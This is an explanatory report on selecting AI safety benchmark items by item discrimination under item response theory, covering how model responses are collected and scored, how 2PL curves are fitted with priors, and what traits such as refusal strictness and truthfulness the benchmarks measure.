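# Choosing AI safety evaluation items by how well they separate models, and whether the choice holds for new models

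## What item discrimination measures and why safety evaluators use it

Item discrimination measures how sharply a test question separates test-takers who have more of the trait being tested from those who have less. It comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure knowledge, aptitude and other traits by testing, and exam boards use it to decide which questions to keep. Researchers began applying it to language-processing software in the 2010s, and in 2026 two groups applied it to safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts used to check whether a language model refuses dangerous requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. In psychometric terms, each prompt and its scoring rule together form an item. If discrimination works for language models as it does for students, a few dozen well-chosen items could rank models almost as well as several thousand.

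Safety benchmarks are large, and many of their items do little to tell models apart. AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, has 5,694 prompts, and the multiple-choice SafetyBench has 11,435. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimate that running modern suites in full takes around 100,000 responses, most of which carry little information about how models rank. One of the six benchmarks they studied, Anthropic Red Team, consists of 1,000 adversarial dialogues that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Of the 77 models they examined, 67 handled more than 95% of it safely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found many items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, even though these items cost as much to run as any others.

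The cost of running a test item depends on the kind of test. A single chat prompt is cheap, but a large suite of them can be expensive. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluation should borrow from human testing, reports that running one model through HELM, a broad academic suite, takes over 4,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 in API fees. Tests of agents, in which a model takes many steps with tools, cost far more per item. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and one pass of a frontier model through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829. Some outside safety testers also have less time than before. Those quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often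 through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

The argument that choosing items by discrimination saves money is strongest for agent tests, but both 2026 safety studies used single prompts and single responses. The method also requires first running the whole pool on many models to learn which items discriminate. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend it for benchmarks that evaluators will run repeatedly, and advise running the full benchmark when the test is short or will be run only once. Repeated testing is fairly common in safety work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have in mind developers who want to check every training checkpoint or minor update, as well as small laboratories and auditors with little compute.

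### The table of responses

Measuring item discrimination starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the model gave the response that the benchmark rewards and 0 if it did not. The rewarded response depends on the benchmark. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, generally rewards refusals. OR-Bench-Hard penalises over-refusal, so it rewards answering its requests, which look harmful but are benign. TruthfulQA rewards true statements. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe, so a wrong answer scores 1.

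Psychometricians say that a model "passes" an item when the cell holds a 1, and they call the trait behind the passes "ability". Both words come from school testing and can mislead, because a model with high ability on the WMDP table knows less biology, or at least shows less of it. Reducing every response to two values also loses detail. Judges in AIR-Bench grade how severe a violation is, but Spagliardi and colleagues reduced those grades to safe or unsafe, and they list the lost detail among the limits of their study.

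A small invented table shows what discrimination picks out. Six models, A to F, answer five items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 50% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Correlation with the other items | undefined | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.13 |

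### Discrimination as a correlation

The oldest measure of discrimination, shown in the last row, is the correlation between an item's column of 0s and 1s and the models' scores on the remaining items. Leaving the item out of the score stops it from correlating with itself. A high value means that the models that pass the item are mostly those that do well on the other items.

Item 1 has no correlation because every model passes it, so its scores don't vary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop such items before any analysis. Models must disagree on an item for it to discriminate, but items 2 and 5 show that disagreement is not enough. Half the models pass each of them, so judging by pass rates alone, they seem equally good at separating models. But the models that pass item 2 average 3 passes on the other four items, while those that fail it average 2. The models that pass item 5 average 2.3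 passes on the other items, while those that fail it average 2.7, so passing item 5 is, if anything, a faint sign of weakness.

This correlation belongs to classical test theory, the framework that dominated testing until item response theory arrived. It is easy to compute, and in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, a teaching module for test developers, Hambleton and Jones (1993) count the small sample it needs as an advantage. They say its main weakness is that the value depends on who took the test. The same item tends to have a higher correlation in a varied group than in a uniform one. As an extreme example from the invented table, items 2 and 3 would have been constant columns like item 1, with no discrimination, if only D, E and F had taken the test.

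### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory tries to get round this by describing each item with a curve instead of a correlation. The curve gives the chance of passing the item at every level of ability. The version that both safety studies use is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given language model passes a given item. θ (theta) is the language model's ability, a single number that applies to all the items. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is 0.5, since the exponent is zero when θ equals b. Ability and difficulty are therefore on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around that point, where the slope of the curve is a/4. As θ rises above b, P approaches 1, and it does so faster when a is large.

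θ, a and b can't be observed directly, so a fitting procedure estimates them by finding the values that make the observed table of 0s and 1s most probable. The procedure also needs a convention for the scale's zero point and unit. A common convention sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a model at θ = 1.2 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the models used for the fit.

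The two definitions of discrimination usually identify the same items as good. Hambleton and Jones, following the psychometrician Frederic Lord, note that under certain conditions, such as the absence of guessing, the item–test correlation and the parameter a roughly rise and fall together. A correlation can show that an item separates strong from weak test-takers, and the curve also shows the ability level at which it does so.

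The simpler one-parameter model, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination a and lets only difficulty vary. If it described safety benchmarks well, choosing items by discrimination would be pointless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks. Likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted values of a varied about tenfold within every benchmark. However, the one-parameter model did better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter more heavily. They attributed this to the penalty, because equal discrimination contradicts the tenfold spread. That seems reasonable, although with fewer than 200 AI models in the fit, the estimates of a would vary somewhat even if the items discriminated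 equally.

Very low or negative discrimination values can help identify faulty items. A negative value means that weaker systems pass the item more often than stronger ones, which on a test of knowledge usually points to a fault in the item. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues fitted such curves to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and allowed negative values so that they could find these faults. Their most negative item is a question about why demand for rentals fell, and its answer key gives a rise in demand for better housing as the reason. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found that many low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had wrong labels. They allowed only positive values, as Spagliardi and colleagues do, so an item that weaker systems pass more often can only get a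 value near zero, where it looks the same as a noisy item.

### How much one response tells an evaluator

For example, two items might have the same difficulty, b = 0, but different discrimination, a = 2 and a = 0.5. Suppose a weaker model at θ = −0.5 and a stronger one at θ = +0.5 attempt both. On the steep item (a = 2), the formula gives the weaker model a 27% chance of passing and the stronger one 73%. On the shallow item (a = 0.5), the chances are 44% and 56%.

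If each model tries each item once, the stronger model passes the steep item while the weaker one fails it 53% of the time, and the reverse happens 7% of the time. On the shallow item, these figures are 32% and 19%. In the remaining cases both models pass or both fail, so the result doesn't show which is stronger. When the results differ, the steep item ranks the models correctly about seven times as often as incorrectly, compared with less than twice as often for the shallow item.

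Fisher information puts a number on this difference. It measures how much one response narrows the estimate of θ, and for the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a² P (1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 1/4, when P = 1/2, and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. An item therefore gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, with a maximum of a²/4 when the two are equal. Because information depends on the square of a, differences in discrimination have a large effect. At θ = 0, the steep item gives 1 unit of information and the shallow one gives 0.0625, a ratio of 16.

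Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate, roughly the typical size of its error, is

SE = 1 / √(sum of the information from all items given)

To bring the standard error at θ = 0 down to 0.5, an evaluator needs 4 units of information, which takes four items like the steep one or 64 like the shallow one. This reduction in the number of items is the whole statistical case for selecting them by discrimination. Adding up information across items is valid only if responses are independent of one another once ability is fixed, which psychometricians call local independence. Two paraphrases of the same request would violate this assumption, because the second adds much less information than the formula implies.

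The advantage of the steep item is also narrow, as the two items show when ability moves away from their common difficulty.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | Chance of passing, a = 0.5 | Information, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 62% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 82% | 0.037 |

At θ = 3, the steep item gives about a quarter as much information as the shallow one, because a model that strong passes it almost every time. High discrimination (a) is useful only when an item's difficulty is near the ability of the models under test. Adaptive testing therefore picks each item to match the ability suggested by the model's answers so far.

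Item response theory appeals to safety evaluators partly because it spreads out models that crowd together at the top. On Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues found that the 67 models with safety scores above 0.95 ranged from θ = 1.19 to θ = 6.06, and that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart. On 1,000 prompts, those scores correspond to about 43 unsafe responses and about 1. That difference is real, but the wide gap in θ partly reflects how a logistic scale stretches near its ends. Each item also gives little information about models that pass nearly everything, so their θ estimates have large standard errors. Ranking the safest models precisely requires items that some of them fail.

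### From school examinations to safety benchmarks

Lord set out the theory in his doctoral thesis, published in 1952. He wanted to describe test-takers in a way that did not depend on which questions they got. Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic curves in technical reports of 1957 and 1958, which became widely available in 1968, and Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. The theory became practical to use only once computers could estimate the parameters. It now underlies large examinations such as the GRE and TOEFL.

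In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied item response theory to textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To their knowledge, they were the first in language processing to do so. They calibrated the items on human responses, with close to a thousand crowd workers labelling each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, and then used the fitted items to score software on the human scale. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues instead used 161 systems from a public leaderboard as the test-takers, on 11,873 questions. They used the results to compare ways of choosing which items to annotate first, including Fisher information.

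That change made the method practical for language models, because leaderboards already hold the response tables needed for a fit. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their method on 102 models from one such leaderboard, then used it to choose items adaptively for models partway through training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it predicted results on a related benchmark better than random sampling did, and fluctuated less, with fifty times fewer items. Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same framework to six safety benchmarks in June 2026. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, followed with eight benchmarks and 192 models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used a scoring approach inspired by the theory to estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months.

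The tools were built for different data, though. Hambleton and Jones generally advise having more than 500 test-takers to fit item response curves. The safety studies had between 29 and 192 models, on pools of up to 11,435 items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI evaluations reverse the usual proportion of test-takers to items. They add that the abilities of AI models may cluster, while the standard methods expect a smooth spread.

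### Separates on what, and among which models

A high discrimination leaves two things open, and both matter more for safety than for arithmetic tests.

High discrimination doesn't show which trait an item separates models on. Each definition measures an item against the other items in the pool. The correlation uses their total score, and θ is the single trait that best accounts for the responses to all of them. An item with a high a is therefore consistent with the rest of the pool, but the pool may measure something other than safety. Suppose an evaluator mixes a few over-refusal prompts into a large set of harmful requests. Models that refuse readily will pass the harmful requests and fail the over-refusal prompts, so the over-refusal prompts will have negative correlations. A negative correlation on a reading test would suggest a wrong answer key, but these prompts are sound, and discarding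 them would leave a test that rewards refusing everything.

An item that separates one group of models may not separate another. Hambleton and Jones write that in item response theory, unlike classical test theory, item parameters do not depend on the group tested, provided the curves fit the data. They call this perhaps the most important difference between the two theories. Safety researchers claim much less. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and are not intrinsic properties of the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that a successful short test does not show that its items will stay informative for future models. Evaluators mostly want short tests for models that do not exist yet, so it matters a good deal whether item parameters stay at least roughly the same from one generation of language models to the next.

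## Collecting model responses and estimating discrimination

Estimates of item parameters can hold for new models only if they were sound for the old ones. Whether they are sound depends on how the responses were collected and scored, and on a fitting procedure that must estimate thousands of item parameters from at most a few hundred models.

### The data behind the two safety studies

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own responses by sending 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to up to 192 chat models through OpenRouter, a service that hosts access to many companies' models. They recorded one response per prompt, cut off at 1,024 tokens, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The models range from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, and 36 of them are Alibaba's Qwen models. The only models from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation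 are the small "mini" and "nano" versions, so despite its size, the sample provides limited evidence about the strongest proprietary models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string match | 520 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 |
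| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | over-refusal | language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string match | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | text-similarity score | 817 |

Of the 192 models, 169 gave complete responses on all eight benchmarks. The judge failed on at least one item for 35 of those, which left 134 models for the analyses that require complete data.

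Spagliardi and colleagues took most of their data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran only the two multiple-choice benchmarks themselves. Those runs covered 29 models, took a day and cost about $100.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | HELM Safety |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | HELM Safety |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | HELM Safety |
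| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | HELM Safety |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | own runs |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | own runs |

On the four HELM benchmarks a response counts as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category.

Both groups tested their chosen items on models they had kept out of calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on a random 75% of the models in each of 20 splits. Spagliardi and colleagues held out 10 models at a time, over 70 to 100 splits. For SafetyBench, that leaves 19 models for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items.

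### Which models to include

The calibration models should cover the range of ability of the models the test will be used on. If their abilities are all well above an item's difficulty, nearly all of them pass it, and the few failures provide little information about how steep the item's curve is. Researchers often narrow the range for convenience. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about 100 of the highest-ranked open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which kept the experiment manageable but left out weak models and all frontier models.

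The spread of ability among the calibration models also affects an item's estimated discrimination, a, because the unit of the ability scale is usually one standard deviation of those models' abilities. Suppose an item has a = 2 in a varied group. In a group with half the spread, the unit is half as large, so the same item gets a = 1, although every model's chance of passing it is unchanged. The value of a also depends on notation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by a constant of 1.702 in the exponent, so a value of 1 in that paper equals about 1.7 in the plain formula. Raw discrimination values from two studies therefore have to be put on the same scale before they can be compared.

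Near-copies make a group of models look larger than it is, because the fitting procedure treats every row of responses as independent evidence. If ten rows are versions of one model, and an item happens to separate that model from the rest, the procedure counts this ten times as evidence that the item's curve is steep. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, guarded against this by choosing 114 models so that no two had response patterns correlated at 0.8 or more. They still think the effective number of independent test-takers is below 114, because models share training data and methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues were less strict. Their list includes GPT-4o mini twice, once under its general name and once as a dated snapshot, and they found two catalogue entries that seem to run the same weights.

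The number of models needed depends on the parameter. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the standard errors of item parameters shrank roughly with the square root of the number of models, so halving them took four times as many models. Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination because it mostly follows an item's pass rate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from only 12 models, then repeated the fit with each model left out in turn. The new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. This test is fairly easy to pass because each new fit uses 11 of the same 12 models, and it did not cover discrimination.

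Collecting a few hundred rows is expensive unless others have published theirs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every model's result on every item, since average scores alone cannot show which items discriminate. Spagliardi and colleagues could include four of their six benchmarks only because HELM publishes item-level results.

### Scoring the responses

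A single response can be noisy even at temperature zero. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same endpoints again, the median endpoint got a different score on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA judge measures how similar an answer is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can flip the score.

This noise lowers discrimination. As a rough calculation, suppose every score has the same chance of flipping. A 25% disagreement between two runs would then mean that about 15% of the scores in each run had flipped, which would flatten an item's curve to about 70% of its true slope. With 2.8% disagreement, the slope would be 97% of its true value. In practice, flips probably cluster on items whose answers land near the cut-off, so some TruthfulQA items may look poor because of the judge even though the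 question is fine. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to the judges themselves to test whether a judge's scoring stays stable when its prompt varies.

Asking each question several times removes part of the noise. The 2PL can easily use the repeated answers by replacing each 0 or 1 with a count of passes out of n attempts. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses such counts for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents whose leaderboard requires five attempts per task. But Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries to one model do not create more test-takers. An evaluator with a fixed budget will usually learn more about the items by adding models than by repeating questions, except perhaps where the judge is as unstable as the one for TruthfulQA.

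Broken records can look like very weak models. Bulut checked task-level results against the published scores for 41 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and found two that did not match. One run had a published score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unresolved. If it had stayed in the table, it would have looked like a model that failed every task, even the easiest.

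### Items that drop out

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items because no model had answered them or because every model got the same score. Models are especially likely to all give the same answer on safety items. Land and Bikel used seven benchmarks, several of which ask a model to pick the better of two or more responses. They dropped 8% of the items because all the generative models gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items. Their filters removed 359 of 1,050 items from the easiest safety part of one benchmark, RM-Bench, compared with 30 of 1,415 from its hardest mathematics part.

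When choosing fixed short tests, Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. An item that only one of M models fails has a variance of roughly 1/M, so with 82 models or fewer, a single failure is enough to keep it. The data on such an item are thin, because the only information about its slope is which model failed.

### Fitting the curves

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit the 2PL by marginal maximum likelihood, which avoids estimating a separate ability for each model while it fits the items. It assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each model, the software computes how probable the observed row of 0s and 1s would be at every possible ability, then averages over the normal distribution. Multiplying the results for all models gives the quantity to maximise:

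L(a, b) = ∏ₘ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ P^x (1 − P)^(1−x) ] φ(θ) dθ

The outer product runs over models m and the inner one over items j. P is the 2PL probability for item j at ability θ, x is the observed 0 or 1, and φ is the normal density. The software typically alternates between two steps. It uses the current item curves to compute how probable each ability is for each model, then refits the curves with those probabilities as weights. Once the curves stop changing, it uses them to estimate each model's ability.

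With few models, this procedure can fail on the items that seem to separate the models best. Suppose six models have abilities of −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, and the top three pass an item while the bottom three fail it. The table shows how well different values of a fit those six results when b is fixed at 0.

| Discrimination a | Probability of the six results | Prior density of a | Product |
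|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 1.4 | 14% | 0.27 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Judged by the second column alone, a steeper curve is always better. The best curve is a vertical step, so a has no finite best value and keeps growing until the software reaches its iteration cap.

An item can easily split the models perfectly by luck. If exactly one of 19 models fails an item for reasons unrelated to ability, there is a 1 in 19 chance that it is the weakest model, in which case the split is perfect. In a pool of thousands of items, many will get a very large discrimination estimate this way. If nearly every model passes an item, the fit can also keep improving as the item's difficulty, b, falls towards minus infinity.

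A prior prevents both. It is a distribution that gives the plausibility of each parameter value before any data are seen, and the fit multiplies the likelihood by it. The third column of the table uses the prior that Spagliardi and colleagues put on a, a log-normal distribution with a median of 1. The product peaks at about a = 1.4, a sensible value for an item that has split six models correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also put a log-normal prior on a, and a normal prior on the item's intercept. The intercept is −ab, the constant term when a(θ − b) is multiplied out, and it sets the chance that an average model passes. With these priors, the items with the highest discrimination on AdvBench and HarmBench kept about twice as much of it when refitted on other models.

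When the responses give little information about an item's discrimination, though, its fitted a stays near the values most likely under the prior, and differences in a between such items mean little.

Other fitting methods balance accuracy against speed differently. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, which approximates the distribution of the unknown parameters with a simpler one and improves the approximation in small steps. All their fits and item selections took one to two hours in total on ordinary processors. Markov chain Monte Carlo is slower, but it draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values, which show how uncertain each parameter estimate is. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to estimate the parameters.

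### Why both studies settled on the 2PL

The 2PL is one of a family of nested models. The most general, the four-parameter model, is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the floor, the chance that a very weak model passes, for instance by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that a very strong model passes, which can be below 1. The three-parameter model fixes d at 1, and the 2PL also fixes c at 0.

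Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four versions on each benchmark, using two criteria that measure fit and subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. The penalty is 2 points under the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of models, about 5.1 points here, under the Bayesian criterion (BIC). Adding a floor improved the AIC only on HarmBench, which they think may be because the judge passes some bad responses. Adding a ceiling never helped. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter fit had a lower likelihood than the three-parameter fit, which is impossible at a true maximum and shows that the search had failed.

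The one-parameter model is harder to rule out. AIC favoured the 2PL on every benchmark, while BIC favoured the one-parameter model on all but Health-ORSC. The AIC differences imply that letting each item have its own slope improved the fit by between 2.6 points per item, on TruthfulQA and OR-Bench-Hard, and 5.8 points, on Health-ORSC. If all items discriminated equally, the average gain would be about 1 point. So the slopes do seem to differ, but on most of these benchmarks the gain was too small to offset BIC's penalty of 5.1 points per item.

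The small cohort does not fully explain this result, because Bulut fitted the same two statistical models to a cohort of nearly the same size, 166 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, and both criteria favoured the 2PL, with a gain of about 7.3 points per task. Differences in discrimination appear to be weaker, or at least noisier, on the safety benchmarks than on that coding test. The choice of statistical model matters for picking items but hardly affects how AI models rank on a full benchmark, since Bulut's two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

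### Checking whether the fit can recover discrimination

Jiang and colleagues tested the fitting methods on artificial data, where the true parameters are known. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated response tables from three item response models, and fitted them with marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the neural method. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when few models had been tested or when abilities were far from normally distributed.

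Bulut cites their finding that item parameters are recovered poorly with 30 test-takers. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for SafetyBench and WMDP, and fewer once they had held some out, so individual discrimination values on those two benchmarks deserve little trust. Estimation error also adds to the spread of the fitted values, which may partly explain why they vary most, relative to their mean, on these two benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about six times as many models, which is better but still well below what Hambleton and Jones advise.

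Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators check recovery on their own data. The evaluator fits the model, treats the fitted abilities and item parameters as the truth, and uses the 2PL formula to generate a new table of 0s and 1s of the same size. Fitting that table and comparing the new values of a with the ones that generated it shows how accurately a can be estimated from a cohort of this size. The check requires no more model queries. Its result is a best case, because the artificial data follow the 2PL exactly and contain no near-copies. Bulut ran a version with 160 simulated leaderboards and recovered task difficulties almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96. However, his main model gives all tasks the same slope, so this result is evidence only about recovering difficulty.

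A more common check is to compare each item's predicted pass rate with its observed one. Spagliardi and colleagues did this and found typical errors of 0.04 or less on every benchmark. But an item's estimated difficulty can shift to match its pass rate whatever its estimated discrimination is, so close agreement is weak evidence that the discrimination is right.

### Using more than pass or fail

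On a multiple-choice item, a model that gives the correct option a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% both score 1. Takayama and Shimizu keep the difference. They take the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, rescale them to add up to 1, and enter the probability q of the correct option where the 0 or 1 would go. Each response then contributes

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

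to the fit. When q is exactly 0 or 1, this is the ordinary 2PL likelihood, so models with and without available probabilities can share one table.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with pass–fail scores gave slightly smaller errors in the item estimates than adding another 100 pass–fail models. But adding a few pass–fail models to a group that already had probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the procedure gives noisy and precise responses equal weight. How much the probabilities help depends on how noisy they are, and they assumed that noise level.

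They also assume that probabilities and pass–fail scores agree on average, which real data did not fully support. For 22 models with both kinds of data on MMLU, pass–fail scores tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. A model that assigns 60% probability to the right option on every item has an average probability of 0.6 but passes every item.

Many companies do not expose these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for its final choice. The method could suit SafetyBench or WMDP when the models are open-weight. Refusal tests have no fixed answer options, so the nearest equivalent would be to sample several responses to each prompt and use the share that the judge passes.

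Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, instead add information about which wrong option a model picked. They use signal detection theory, which describes how an observer picks out a signal from noise. Every option has a baseline plausibility. A model "knows" the item with a probability that depends on its ability, and knowing it adds an amount d, called the item's discrimination, to the plausibility of the correct option. With four equally plausible options, a model that does not know the answer picks the right one 25% of the time. If d is 2.2, a model that knows it does so 75% of the time.

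This d (unrelated to the ceiling in the four-parameter model) is the size of the gap between knowing and not knowing, whereas the 2PL's a measures how quickly success rises with ability. Other parameters in their model control how strongly knowing depends on ability, so an item could have a large d and still do little to separate models of slightly different ability. They fitted the method to 213 models from a public leaderboard, using only tests of knowledge and reasoning.

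### When stronger models fail more often

Land and Bikel used negative discrimination to search systematically for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items. They fitted the four-parameter curve to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1, where the strongest models are expected to agree with the key, and once with a ceiling of 0, where they are expected to reject it. If the second fit explained the responses better, they flagged the item for review, ranking the clearest cases first. Of the top 200 items, 95% had wrong labels, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing the judgments of several strong models.

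Ranking items by their correlation with the models' scores on the remaining items is much simpler than the double fit and does nearly as well on the worst cases. It found wrong labels in 98 of the top 100 items, the same number as the double fit, and in 88% of the top 200. Ranking by low a in an ordinary 2PL found them in 95% and 72.5%. The search also works with few models, provided they span the range of ability. With 29 models, 90% of the top 100 items were mislabelled, and with seven, 71%.

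In the safety parts of these benchmarks, between 4% and 7% of the fitted items were also on the list. Some of those items may be sound, since weak models may guess at random on a hard question while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel say it is impossible to tell this from a bad label using the responses alone.

A judge, rather than an answer key, scores responses to open-ended safety prompts, and it can be wrong in a similar way. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases could fail a response that redirects a dangerous request towards something safe without using any of them. If stronger models give such responses more often, the item will seem to have negative discrimination, with weaker models scoring higher, even though the prompt is fine.

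The fitted discriminations could not have revealed such items in either safety study, because both studies allowed only positive values. Computing the simple correlations before the fit would reveal them with very little computation. Someone then has to read the items, since sound over-refusal prompts can also have negative correlations.

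## Finding out what the items separate models on

An item with high discrimination, a, closely follows the scale fitted to the pool, whatever that scale measures. On safety data it may measure caution, but it may also measure general capability or how well a model's phrasing suits the judge. Sometimes the scale reflects something outside the models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a continually updated version of AIR-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores entirely because filters on the companies' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Items calibrated on such responses would partly separate models with a filter from models without one.

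To find out what a scale measures, an evaluator can test how many traits the item pool measures, orient the scores consistently, and then choose whether to fit the traits separately or in one multidimensional model. The evaluator can then name each trait and check the name against evidence from outside the pool.

### How many traits a safety suite measures

Factor analysis accounts for the correlations among many scores with a smaller number of underlying traits, or factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the 134 models with complete data. They first fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave every model eight abilities. They then described each ability as a weighted sum of shared factors plus a remainder specific to the benchmark:

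θₖ = λₖ₁F₁ + λₖ₂F₂ + … + eₖ

θₖ is a model's ability on benchmark k, and F₁ and F₂ are its positions on the factors. The weights λ, known as loadings, set how strongly the benchmark follows each factor.

One factor accounted for 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two for 69% and three for 77%. If safety were a single trait, one factor would account for nearly all the variance apart from measurement error. The paper uses three factors, each named after the benchmarks that load on it.

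| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text similarity, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | string match |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal benchmark (between −0.67 and −0.77). Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

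Fonseca Rivera and colleagues claim only that there are at least two traits, and the case for the third is weaker. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data, retained three factors in one version and two in another. They also fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the item responses and tested them on held-out AI models. The log-likelihood of the held-out responses rose by 14,718 with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth, but BIC favoured two dimensions.

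The benchmarks may also group by how responses are judged, a possibility Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The three judged by a language model fall under refusal strictness, the one judged by string matching falls under contextual harm, and the one judged by a classifier falls under truthfulness. "Contextual harm" is also an odd name for what AdvBench measures, since that benchmark consists of plain harmful instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the names by looking at which benchmarks grouped together, a step they say they "eyeballed carefully" and would like to see validated further.

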